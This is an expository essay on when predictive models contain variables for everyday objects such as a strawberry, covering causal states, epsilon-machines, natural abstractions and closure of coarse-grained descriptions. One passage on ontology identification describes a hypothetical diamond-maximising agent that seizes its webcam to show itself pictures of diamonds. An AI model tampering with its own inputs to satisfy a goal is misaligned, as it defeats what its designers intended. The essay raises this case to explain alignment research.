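# When a Predictive Model Contains Variables for Everyday Objects

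## What does it mean for a predictive model to contain an object?

A predictive model assigns probabilities to observations that have not yet arrived. Weather models predict tomorrow's rainfall, language models predict the next word of a text, and video models predict the next frame from a camera. People mostly predict by thinking about objects. For example, they expect a cup to stay where it is because they think of it as a cup standing on a table. A predictive model is scored only on its forecasts, so the scoring does not require it to predict this way. Physicists, statisticians, neuroscientists and AI researchers have all studied whether it will do so anyway, using terms as different as macrostates, latent variables, representations and world models.

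A webcam points at a strawberry on a plate on a kitchen table. A neural network receives each frame and is trained to predict the next one by giving probabilities for the colour of every pixel. When someone nudges the plate, a red patch slides across the image, and the trained network predicts where the red will be. Does anything inside the network stand for the strawberry? The same question arises if we replace the camera with a simulation, so that the input is the position and velocity of every particle in the room and the output is where they will all be a moment later. Some of those particles make up the strawberry, but the input doesn't mark which ones.

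### Probability, information and levels of description

A small toy supplies most of the vocabulary. A strawberry sits in one of eight slots along a tray. Its slot is a *random variable*, a quantity that can take several values with some uncertainty about which. A *probability distribution* gives each value its probability, so if the slots are equally likely each gets 1/8. *Entropy* measures how much uncertainty a distribution leaves, in bits:

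$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the strawberry is equally likely to be in any of eight slots, its location has an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find it.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X|Y)$ is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. A blurry camera that shows only which half of the tray is red leaves four possible slots. This reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2, so the camera image carries 1 bit of information about the slot.

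*KL divergence*, $D(P\|Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, compares two distributions over the same values. It is the average extra surprise, in bits, from forecasting with Q when the truth is P. If someone eats the strawberry on three days out of four, the divergence for a model that gives even odds is about 0.19 bits a day. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Now the strawberry rolls one slot left or right each second, depending on a coin toss, and turns back at the ends. Once we know its present slot, its earlier slots don't help us predict the next one. A sequence with this property is a *Markov chain*. If the strawberry had momentum, the sequence of slots would no longer be a Markov chain, because the previous slot would help show which way it was rolling. The slot and direction together could still form one.

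A *microstate* is a complete description of a system at the finest level considered. For a glass of water, it is the position and momentum of every molecule. A *coarse-graining* is a function that maps many fine-grained states to one coarser state, and a *macrovariable* is a variable whose value is given by such a function of the microstate or its history. Temperature is the usual example. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) writes the relation as $Z_t = f(X_t)$, where X is the microscopic process and Z the macroscopic one, and notes that warming the water is easy but altering the momentum of one chosen molecule is almost impossible. A macrovariable can have far fewer possible values than the system has microstates. A grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each red or white, has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states, while the column on which a red patch is centred has 100 possible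 values, at most 6.6 bits. An *object variable* is a macrovariable that tracks the presence, position or properties of a thing people recognise, such as the strawberry's slot.

A *latent variable*, by contrast, belongs to a model. Nobody observes it directly, but it helps explain the observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die with an unknown bias. No single roll shows the bias, but once you know it, the rolls are independent, so the bias accounts for everything the rolls have in common. Asking whether a model contains a strawberry roughly means asking whether some latent variable in the model corresponds to some macrovariable of the kitchen.

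### Four claims that can come apart

"The model has a concept of the strawberry" can mean any of the following, and people often slide from one to another:

- The world has a macrovariable, here the strawberry's position, that a small amount of information predicts well.
- The predictor computes that macrovariable.
- The predictor holds it in a form that a simple procedure can read out, and its predictions depend on it.
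- The macrovariable matches what people mean by "strawberry".

The claim about the world looks as if it should be true or false whether or not anyone builds a predictor. That is only partly right. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, asked whether the macrostates of thermodynamics are objective or reflect the observer's ignorance, and concluded that they are both. One starts from the quantities an observer can measure and refines the grouping of microstates until the groups predict their own future as a Markov chain. What the observer can measure is a fact about the observer; whether a given grouping is Markovian is a fact about the dynamics. (Shalizi and Moore identify the resulting groups with "causal states", classes of past histories that give the same probabilities for the future.)

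How good a macrovariable is also depends on which questions it is used to answer and how accurate the answers need to be. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines the "leakiness" of a short summary of a system relative to a set of queries. Of all the distributions over microstates consistent with the summary, Millidge uses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the summary. Leakiness is the gap between the answers this distribution gives to the queries and the answers the real system gives, typically measured as a KL divergence. If a handful of numbers replaces the trillions of atoms in a block rolling down a plane, leakiness is very low for queries about the block's speed and very high for queries about its temperature.

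Accurate forecasts do not show that a predictor computes the macrovariable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences. It would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game. Carrying information about a variable is not enough either, because the raw pixels of a frame that shows the strawberry carry information about where it is. The paper therefore counts a variable as *learned* only if no comparably simple function of the raw input yields it. This condition matters because simple functions of the input can yield a lot. For a smooth deterministic system with n dimensions, a theorem of Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 successive readings from a single sensor are generally enough to reconstruct the hidden state,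 up to a smooth change of coordinates, so a network whose internal values trace out the hidden system may have done little more than store its recent inputs. A parallel condition applies to the network's output, since finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment is no surprise.

The variable is readable only if a simple function maps the network's internals to it. Li and colleagues divide the network into two stages, one that turns the input into internal activations and one that turns those activations into the output. They then ask whether a simple function of the activations, usually a linear one, gives the same simplified state that an interpretable description would assign to the world. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns camera images into motor commands, and a function of the activations in between gives the robot's place on a floor plan. Researchers who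 train such a function on examples call it a *probe*. The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough one could compute the answer itself. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, cite the output of the retina as a classic case of the right information in the wrong format. Those signals carry the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout cannot recover it without further processing.

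A probe can read a variable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, because the second stage of the network might draw on a different part of the activations. To test whether the network uses the variable, one has to change it and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues describe a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held the neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. This is good evidence that the network uses the variable, even though sentiment alone is far from enough to determine the next character.

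Researchers differ over how much of this the word "representation" should cover. Baker and colleagues distinguish between carrying information, being useful, having a usable format and being used, and decline to say which combination is the correct notion. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) similarly objects that "world model" has no precise definition, and describes the empirical findings as mixed. Two people can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it represents the strawberry.

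Even if a variable can be read from the model and the model uses it, it may not represent the strawberry. In a kitchen where the strawberry is the only red thing, a variable for the red patch and a variable for the fruit have the same value on every frame, so forecasting accuracy can't show which one the model contains. Testing the model with a plastic strawberry would help tell them apart, because it is red but not a fruit.

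### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, proposed the best-known conjecture that joins these claims. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three parts. *Abstractability* is the claim that the information about a system that matters far away from it has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear has a huge number of atoms, but little besides its angle of rotation affects the rest of the machine. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these small summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will come to use them.

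Abstractability is a version of the claim about the world, but it requires the summary to predict what happens at a distance rather than its own future. Convergence covers both the claim that predictors compute the macrovariable and the claim that their predictions depend on it. Human-compatibility is the claim that the variables match human concepts. None of the three parts concerns the format in which a network stores a variable. The whole hypothesis could hold for a network that encodes the gear's angle in a way no simple probe can decode, so anyone who hopes to find object variables in a trained network needs a further assumption about format.

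The hypothesis also has stronger and weaker versions, which the essay distinguishes using John Maxwell's terms. Under the *unique* abstraction hypothesis, people and machines will both arrive at one definitive set of abstractions. The weaker *useful* abstraction hypothesis says that the stock of good abstractions is limited, but different minds may draw different ones from it. Evidence that human cultures divide up the world in different ways counts much more against the unique version than the useful one. The essay qualifies even the strong version, saying that machines should develop abstractions like ours when their prior knowledge is like ours, which it may not be.

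### What "correspond" could mean

Wentworth and Lorell consider two models that give identical probabilities to every observation but explain the observations with different latent variables. In the strictest sense, two variables correspond if each determines the other, as with a position in centimetres and the same position in inches. In a looser sense, only one needs to determine the other. For example, if the network's variable records both the strawberry's slot and its ripeness, and a person's variable records only the slot, then the network's variable determines the person's but not the reverse. This one-way translation is often enough for someone who wants to inspect the network.

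Trained networks will rarely satisfy either relation exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error. Write A for the person's variable and B for the model's. A is approximately a function of B if $H(A|B)$, the entropy left in A after learning B, is at most some small number of bits. (Two identical copies of A can be independent given B only if B determines A, and the KL divergence from that condition is exactly $H(A|B)$.) On the eight-slot tray, if B gives the right slot 99 times in 100 and otherwise one of the other seven at random, about 0.11 of A's 3 bits of entropy remain.

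An average like this can hide important errors. If one strawberry in a thousand is plastic and the model's variable lumps the two kinds together, the error is only about 0.01 bits, but all of it falls on the cases where someone would most want to tell them apart. These relations also don't limit how complicated the translation may be. A slot number encrypted with a fixed key is still a full relabelling, but a simple probe would fail to decode it.

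### Why the question matters

To make a machine keep the strawberry intact, or to check that its plan will, we need something in the machine's model that the word "strawberry" refers to. *Ontology identification*, an article on this problem in AI alignment, uses a simpler example: an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal should be easy to specify, because diamond has a precise definition: carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised design with vast computing power that considers every program that might be generating its inputs and gives most weight to those that have predicted them best.

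If the input comes from a webcam, a programmer can interpret the candidate programs' outputs, because they are predicted webcam bits. But there is no general rule for calculating a quantity of diamond from a program's internal state, even if one of the programs contains an atom-by-atom simulation of the world. Restating the goal in terms of the input makes matters worse, because an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

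Dictating the model's format would make the goal refer to something, but not necessarily to anything in the real world. Suppose the designers admit only programs that simulate classical atoms, label carbon with the number 6, and define diamond as a 6 bonded to four other 6s. The real world runs on nuclear and quantum physics, so the simplest permitted explanation of a quantum experiment is a gigantic computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer.

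According to the article, more ordinary versions of this problem are likely to arise well before any new physics. A realistic agent would keep a map with several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It could lose track of what "diamond" refers to just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

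## What must the best possible predictor remember?

A predictor that has watched a process for an hour has an hour of history to draw on, and most of it may be useless. If the process is a fair coin, all of it is. If the process is a lamp that flashes red, green and blue in a fixed cycle, only the present colour matters. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved which differences between histories a perfect predictor has to keep. They start from a rule for when two pasts count as the same:

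$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\text{future}\mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\text{future}\mid \overleftarrow{x}')$$

Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A *causal state* is a class of equivalent pasts. The coin has one causal state and the lamp has three. A Markov chain usually has one causal state for each of its own states, but two states that give the same probabilities for every future share a causal state.

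"Every possible future" covers futures of any length. Suppose a camera sees someone set a kitchen timer for either ten or twenty minutes, but can't see the dial afterwards. The two pasts lead to the same forecast for the next frame and for thousands of frames after it, but they belong to different causal states because the bell will ring at different times.

If two pasts are equivalent, they stay equivalent after the same next observation. For any possible next observation x and later event F, "first x, then F" is a possible future, so it has the same probability after both pasts. So does x alone. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of F once x has occurred, which is therefore also the same for both pasts. The present causal state and the next observation thus determine the next causal state, and the predictor can discard the rest of the history. The *epsilon-machine*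 of a process is the rule that assigns pasts to causal states, together with the probabilities of moving from one causal state to another.

Despite the word "causal," this definition describes which futures tend to follow which observed pasts, not what would happen if someone intervened, as Shalizi (2016) stresses in *Prediction Processes*. He also counts at least six independent inventions of the idea, the earliest by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the version with epsilon-machines in 1989.

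### The even process

A machine tosses a fair coin over and over, writing 0 on tails and 11 on heads. The result is the *even process*, a string such as 0110011110 in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length.

To predict the next symbol, we need to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely. If it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1. Nothing else about the past matters, so the process has two causal states, which we can call Even and Odd. The process enters Odd on half of its steps from Even and always leaves again after one step, so it spends 2/3 of its time in Even and 1/3 in Odd. The entropy of the causal state, known as the *statistical complexity*, measures how much the predictor has to remember:

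$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect predictor still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next symbol in Even and none in Odd. The average over time, 2/3 bit per symbol, is the *entropy rate* of the process.

If a predictor doesn't keep track of the parity, the best it can do is forecast a 1 with probability 2/3 every time, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol instead of 0.667. Uncertainty rises because a mixture of different distributions has a higher entropy than its components have on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield's general proof uses the same fact to show that any summary that combines pasts from different causal states predicts worse (apart from pasts that have zero probability). The distinctions in a lossless summary must therefore be at least as fine as those between causal states.

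So the causal state is a function of any lossless summary. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable, so the causal state is the smallest lossless summary. It is also unique up to relabeling. If another lossless summary R has the same entropy as the causal state S, then $H(R|S) = H(R) - H(S) = 0$, so R and S determine each other.

Whatever a perfect predictor stores, then, its memory must determine the causal state, though not necessarily in a form that a probe could read.

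### Why a fixed window is not enough

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives an entropy rate of 2/3 bit for both the even process and a process that tosses a fair coin but never writes two 0s in a row. Both have two causal states. In the process without double 0s, the last symbol shows which state it is in. In the even process, no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough. For any k, a 0 followed by k ones and a 0 followed by k + 1 ones end in the same k symbols, but one run of ones is even and the other is odd. The next symbol is a fair coin toss after the even run and must be 1 after the odd run.

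Perfect prediction usually requires more than a fixed window of past symbols. *Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) surveyed all 1,132,613 epsilon-machines that have six states, two symbols and equally likely transitions, and whose state an observer can determine exactly. In 98% of them, no window of fixed length is enough.

A predictor that sees only a short window of recent symbols can still be very good, even if it isn't perfect. In the even process, a 20-symbol window fails only when it contains nothing but 1s, which happens about once in a thousand times, so the average loss is about 0.00025 bits per symbol. In *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016), Sharan, Kakade and colleagues proved that if the past and future of a process share I bits of mutual information, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ observations has an average KL error of at most I/ℓ, however far back the dependencies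 reach. They see this partly as bad news, because models are usually trained on average error, which long memory reduces only slightly. For example, if someone shuts the strawberry in a drawer for an hour, forgetting it barely increases a network's average error.

### Predicting before the state is known

Now suppose an observer knows the rules of the even process but starts watching partway through. Its *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given what it has seen. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, write the update as

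$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here b is the old belief, a row of probabilities, and each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of writing symbol x while moving from one given state to another. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The observer starts with 2/3 on Even and 1/3 on Odd. If it sees a 1, there are two ways this could have happened. The process was in Even and the coin came up heads (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), or it was in Odd, where a 1 is certain (1/3 × 1 = 1/3). The two are equally likely, so the belief is now even odds. Further symbols change it as follows:

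| Seen so far | Belief in Even | Belief in Odd | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As long as the observer sees only 1s, its belief alternates between the same two distributions. Once it sees a 0, it knows the state with certainty from then on. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) proves that whenever some finite string of symbols can identify the state with certainty, the probability that the observer is still unsure shrinks exponentially with time, and in this example it halves every two symbols.

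For some processes, an observer's belief about the hidden state can keep changing indefinitely. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a source with three hidden states, A, B and C. From A it always writes 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either writes 0 and stays or writes 1 and moves to C, again with equal probability. From C it writes 0 and moves to A or B with equal probability. A 1 shows that the source is in C, but after each 0 that follows, it could be in either A or B. After n 0s in a row, the probability of B is n/(n + 1), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each of these probabilities gives a different forecast and is therefore a separate causal state, so the predictor needs infinitely many states even though the source has only three.

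Jurgens and Crutchfield show that this is typical of hidden Markov chains, processes in which a Markov chain runs out of sight and emits symbols. Their belief states generically form an infinite set, often a fractal one, and the memory needed for perfect prediction can grow without limit. So the best predictor doesn't simply remember what state the world is in. It remembers what the past implies about that state. When the strawberry rolls behind a cereal box, the predictor has to keep a distribution over the places where it might be. (Researchers have looked for such distributions inside trained transformers, the networks behind current language models.)

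### Macrostates as causal states

Shalizi and Moore apply this theory to physics. An observer who can't see the microstate records some function of it, such as a pressure reading. Each reading corresponds to a set of microstates, and a sequence of readings narrows that set. Grouping the sequences that give the same forecast yields the causal states of the readings, and each causal state corresponds to a region in the space of microstates. These regions are the macrostates whose future can be predicted from the current macrostate.

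In a toy version, the strawberry sits on a turntable that moves it one slot per second around eight slots, while a ceiling fan with eight positions turns one step per second above it. The system has 64 microstates. A blurry camera shows only whether the strawberry is in the left or right half of the turntable, so its readings repeat a cycle of four lefts and four rights. The current reading alone doesn't determine the next one, but the past readings do, because they show how long ago the strawberry crossed from one half to the other. The causal states are the eight phases of this cycle, which correspond to the eight slots. The observer has therefore recovered a 3-bit variable for the strawberry's position from a series of 1-bit readings, and this variable does not include the fan's position.

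In physical systems, the causal states can match the original readings, or be finer or coarser. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature are already enough for prediction. A magnet's response to an applied field depends on its past, so the observer has to add the magnetisation, which then replaces the whole history. The rod-shaped molecules in a nematic liquid crystal look the same from both ends, so recording which end points up doesn't improve predictions, and the observer should drop that distinction. The causal states also depend on the interval between readings. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, the old readings don't help predict the new ones, and there is only one causal state.

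So the observer chooses what to measure, how finely and how often, and the dynamics determine the rest. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions." This persuasively explains why thermodynamics can be objective without being the only correct description. But Shalizi and Moore acknowledge that nobody knows why some macrovariables, such as temperature, are useful for almost every system and question. This gap matters for objects too, because a strawberry's position is similarly useful to a cook, a fly and a camera.

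### Perfect prediction of everything picks out no objects

Suppose now that the predictor sees the whole microstate and has to predict all of it. Assume the world is deterministic, with $x_{t+1} = T(x_t)$, and reversible, so two different microstates never lead to the same successor. Classical mechanics has both properties.

Any past that ends in microstate x has the future T(x), T(T(x)) and so on, with probability 1. The earlier part of the past adds nothing, so all pasts that end in x are equivalent. If two pasts end in different microstates, x and x′, their next observations, T(x) and T(x′), also differ because the world is reversible, so the two pasts can't be equivalent. There is therefore exactly one causal state for each microstate, and the smallest lossless summary of the world is its complete description.

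Relaxing the assumptions doesn't help much. In an irreversible world, two microstates with the same successor would share a causal state, but there is no reason to expect such mergers to preserve the strawberry's position as a variable. In a world with randomness, two microstates share a causal state only if they give exactly the same probabilities for everything that follows.

In Shalizi and Moore's example of a cubic centimetre of argon, temperature, pressure and the number of atoms are held fixed, so the internal energy is the only macrovariable that fluctuates. Its entropy is 33.3 bits, whereas a predictor of the microstate has to remember 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. About 87% of the information in the macrovariable is relevant to its own future over steps of a millisecond, compared with half for the microstate over steps of a nanosecond.

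A perfect predictor has all the information needed to compute the strawberry's position, because that position is a function of the microstate. But the microstate also determines every other macrovariable, and perfect prediction gives no reason to prefer one to another. On the turntable there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways to sort the 64 microstates into just two groups. Requiring a variable to predict its own future rules out some candidates but doesn't single one out. The 64 microstates form eight separate cycles of eight. If we choose a starting point in each cycle and count steps from it, we get a variable that moves through eight values as reliably as the strawberry's slot. There are 8⁷, or about two million, such variables that differ by more than their labels. One is the position of the fan, and most of the others combine the positions of the fan and strawberry in ways people wouldn't normally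 name.

### Where coarseness can come from

If perfectly predicting everything yields no variables for objects, a model that has them must predict imperfectly or leave something out. The blurry camera works by leaving things out, but only because the fan doesn't affect its readings. If the fan's shadow fell across the image, the fan's position would help predict the readings and would become part of the causal state. This is a serious concern because, by Takens's theorem, readings from even a single sensor can reveal the state of the whole system. Limited observation gives a coarse model only if the finer detail doesn't affect the readings, or affects them too weakly or randomly to be worth tracking. Whether that holds depends on whether the coarse description is closed.

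The predictor can also see everything but predict only part of it. Rosas and colleagues group together microscopic pasts that give the same forecast for a chosen macrovariable, which usually leaves fewer states. A predictor of the strawberry's slot needs eight states even if it sees the fan. But here we chose a target that already refers to the strawberry. To explain why a model would find the strawberry on its own, we need a target that doesn't mention it, such as pixels.

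The prediction target can change even when the environment stays the same. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, consider a hidden bit that an agent can either hold fixed or replace with a fresh coin toss, getting a noisy reading of the bit after each action. A model that must predict the readings for every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because the agent might hold the bit for any length of time while the evidence builds up. They then attach a simple controller that never holds the bit more than twice before tossing again. A finite number of states is enough to predict the controller and the bit together. Only the set of futures the model has to cover has changed. A network trained on recordings of one agent's behaviour may therefore have learned a compact model of that behaviour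 rather than of the world the agent acts in.

Finally, the predictor may lack the memory or computing time to keep every distinction, and then it must decide which errors to accept.

### Recovering causal states from data

The discussion so far assumes exact probabilities, but in practice they have to be estimated from data. A standard method, Causal State Splitting Reconstruction, groups strings of past symbols, up to some maximum length L, when a statistical test finds no significant difference between their next-symbol frequencies. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups after the same symbol. With unlimited data and a large enough L, it converges on the true epsilon-machine.

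With limited data, the method can produce more states than necessary even on tiny problems. *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets* (Paulson and Griffin, 2015) constructs a binary sequence in which the string 10 could be matched with either 11 or 00. The method pairs it with 11, the closer match, but 10 and 11 then lead to different groups and have to be separated again. The result has four states, while pairing 10 with 00 would have given three. The paper also proves that finding the smallest machine consistent with a finite sample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

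Choosing L is also a problem. If L is too short, the method misses long-range structure, and if it is too long, most strings appear too rarely to estimate what follows them. *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019), which applies the method to neural recordings from fruit flies, notes that the length of a recording limits how far back the analysis can go. Current applications still tend to be about this size. For instance, *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) converts the waiting times between bursts of radio waves from space into symbols from a small alphabet, then reconstructs epsilon-machines from them.

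A webcam is far outside this range. According to Paulson and Griffin, the running time grows with $k^{2L+1}$, where k is the number of possible symbols. For two symbols and L = 10, that is about two million steps. For the 100 by 100 grid of red and white pixels, each symbol is a whole frame and k is $2^{10{,}000}$, so looking back by a single frame (L = 1) takes about $2^{30{,}000}$ steps.

A cleverer algorithm might need fewer observations, but probably not in general. Sharan and colleagues show that for some hidden Markov models with n states and d symbols, any efficient algorithm needs on the order of $d^{\,c\log n/\epsilon}$ observations to get within an average error of ε, where c is a constant. The proof assumes a standard type of conjecture about which problems are computationally hard. Far fewer observations would contain enough information, but extracting it would take too long.

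These are worst cases, but most things in a kitchen change mostly independently of each other from one second to the next, and a predictor can exploit that. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) calls belief states over a large environment intractably complex and proposes splitting the model into parts that each track their own causal states. On the turntable, separate models of the strawberry and the fan would need eight states each, 16 in total, while a single model of both needs 64.

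## When can a coarse description predict its own future?

Modelling the strawberry and the fan separately works because neither affects the other. But most coarse descriptions leave out something that affects what they keep. For example, a variable Z might record only whether a kitchen timer is ringing. The position of the dial determines when the bell will ring, but a listener can't infer that position from the silence so far. Someone who can see the dial will therefore predict Z better than someone who has only listened.

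Rosas and colleagues compare these two predictors for any macrovariable. The listener needs only the causal states of Z, which belong to Z's own epsilon-machine. For the predictor who sees everything, they define an *upsilon-machine*, which groups microscopic pasts by what they imply for Z alone:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim_{\upsilon} \overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\text{future of } Z\mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\text{future of } Z\mid \overleftarrow{x}')$$

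The states of the upsilon-machine keep every microscopic difference that matters to the future of Z, and no others.

### Information, causal and computational closure

A macrovariable has *information closure* if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. Formally, for every length L,

$$I(\overleftarrow{Z}_t;\overrightarrow{Z}^{\,L}_{t+1}) = I(\overleftarrow{X}_t;\overrightarrow{Z}^{\,L}_{t+1})$$

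A left arrow means everything up to time t, and a right arrow means the next L values. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because the microscopic past determines the past of Z. For the timer, the right side is larger, so Z is not closed.

Under this definition, a prediction of Z's future can use Z's whole past. The blurry camera above the turntable passes because its past readings reveal the strawberry's slot. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives a stricter definition that allows only Z's present value, so a closed Z must be a Markov chain. The camera fails that version because predicting its future readings also requires its earlier ones.

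*Causal closure* means that Z's epsilon-machine and upsilon-machine match, state for state. Anyone who wants to steer Z can then do it by setting Z, without attending to the microscopic details. Rosas and colleagues compare this to software: a program that computes c = a + b gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. (This reading holds only if X leaves out nothing relevant and its probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise causal closure is a fact about prediction.)

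Their first theorem is that information closure and causal closure are equivalent. Causal closure implies information closure because matching machines predict equally well. For the converse, suppose Z's past predicts Z's future as well as the microscopic past does. Z's causal state then keeps all the information the microscopic past has about Z's future. The upsilon state is the smallest summary that does this, so it must be a function of Z's causal state and can be computed from Z's past. Z's causal state is the smallest summary of Z's past that keeps all its information about Z's future, so it must also be a function of the upsilon state, and the two states determine each other.

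*Computational closure* holds for Z if the microscopic causal state always determines Z's causal state. Merging states of the microscopic epsilon-machine then gives the same machine as building one from the coarse-grained data.

According to the second theorem, information closure implies computational closure whenever Z is a function of the present microstate. If two microscopic pasts are in the same causal state, every microscopic future has the same probability after either one. The same is true of every future of Z, because each is a set of microscopic futures. So every upsilon state is a group of microscopic causal states, and if Z is information-closed, its causal states are the same groups.

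The restriction to the present microstate matters. Suppose that each second someone randomly presses a red button, a green button or neither. The presses are independent, so they have a single causal state. "The last colour pressed" predicts its own future as well as the full record of presses does, so it has information closure. But it has two causal states, which can't be produced by merging the presses' single causal state.

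Computational closure does not imply information closure, even when the coarse description is a function of the present state. Rosas and colleagues adapt an example from Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues' comparison of four definitions of a closed level. A chain moves from states 1 and 3 to either 1 or 2, and from states 2 and 4 to either 3 or 4, with equal probability. Write A for states 1 and 2, and B for states 3 and 4. If the chain starts in a random state, the letters look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. Their epsilon-machine has one state, which is trivially a coarse-graining of any other machine, so computational closure holds. But anyone who knows the present state can predict the next letter with certainty, so information closure fails. Computational closure is therefore a weak requirement, while information closure captures the idea of a description whose future can be predicted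 just as well without lower-level detail.

### When merging states works

For a Markov chain there is a simple test of whether merging states is safe: every state in a group must have the same total probability of moving into each group. If it passes, the chain is *strongly lumpable*, and the merged sequence is itself a Markov chain however the original one starts. Here is a chain with four states that we want to merge into A (a1 and a2) and B (b1 and b2):

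| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 | Total to A | Total to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| b2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The four rows all differ, so a predictor of the microstate must distinguish all four states. But a1 and a2 have the same total probabilities of moving into A and into B, and so do b1 and b2. The merged chain therefore stays in A with probability exactly 0.9 and in B with probability exactly 0.8.

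If the row for a2 is changed to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2), the probability of moving to B becomes 0.3 from a2 but stays at 0.1 from a1, so no single number describes the move from A to B. The sequence of letters is also no longer a Markov chain, because the chance of leaving A depends on how long the chain has been there. Just after the chain enters A, it is in a1 about 72% of the time, so its chance of leaving on the next step is 0.156. The longer it stays in A, the more likely it is to be in a2, and the chance of leaving rises towards 0.2.

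Each further A changes the forecast, so the epsilon-machine of the letters has infinitely many states. Merging four microscopic states can't produce infinitely many, so computational closure fails. Information closure also fails, because even the complete record of letters never determines whether the chain is in a1 or a2.

A chain is *weakly lumpable* if the merged sequence is Markov for at least one starting distribution. The chain with states 1 to 4 is only weakly lumpable. Its letters are coin tosses after a random start, but if it starts in state 1, the next letter is always A.

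The third theorem of Rosas and colleagues applies this test to causal states, which form a Markov chain even when the observations don't. Weakly lumpable groupings of the causal states give computationally closed levels, and strongly lumpable groupings give levels with information closure. As in the table, if every causal state in a group gives the same odds for the next group, knowing the exact causal state doesn't help predict the next group any better than knowing the current group. Conversely, any function of the present microstate that has information closure corresponds to a strongly lumpable grouping. The results about strong lumpability assume that the causal states can all reach one another and don't repeat in a fixed cycle, which rules out the turntable.

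Strong lumpability depends only on the transition probabilities. Weak lumpability also depends on how likely each state is, so a small disturbance can destroy it. The theorem is also useful in practice because algorithms for finding lumpable groupings already exist, but they require the epsilon-machine as input, and nobody can reconstruct that for a webcam feed.

### A gas and a memory

Exact closure occurs in standard models from physics and neuroscience. One example, studied by Rosas and colleagues, is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. The microstate lists the chamber of every molecule, so 40 molecules have about a trillion possible microstates. Let Z be the number of molecules in the left chamber. When Z = z, it falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with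 probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are where, so grouping microstates by Z passes the lumpability test. For 40 molecules, the 41 values of Z therefore predict Z's future as well as the full set of microstates does.

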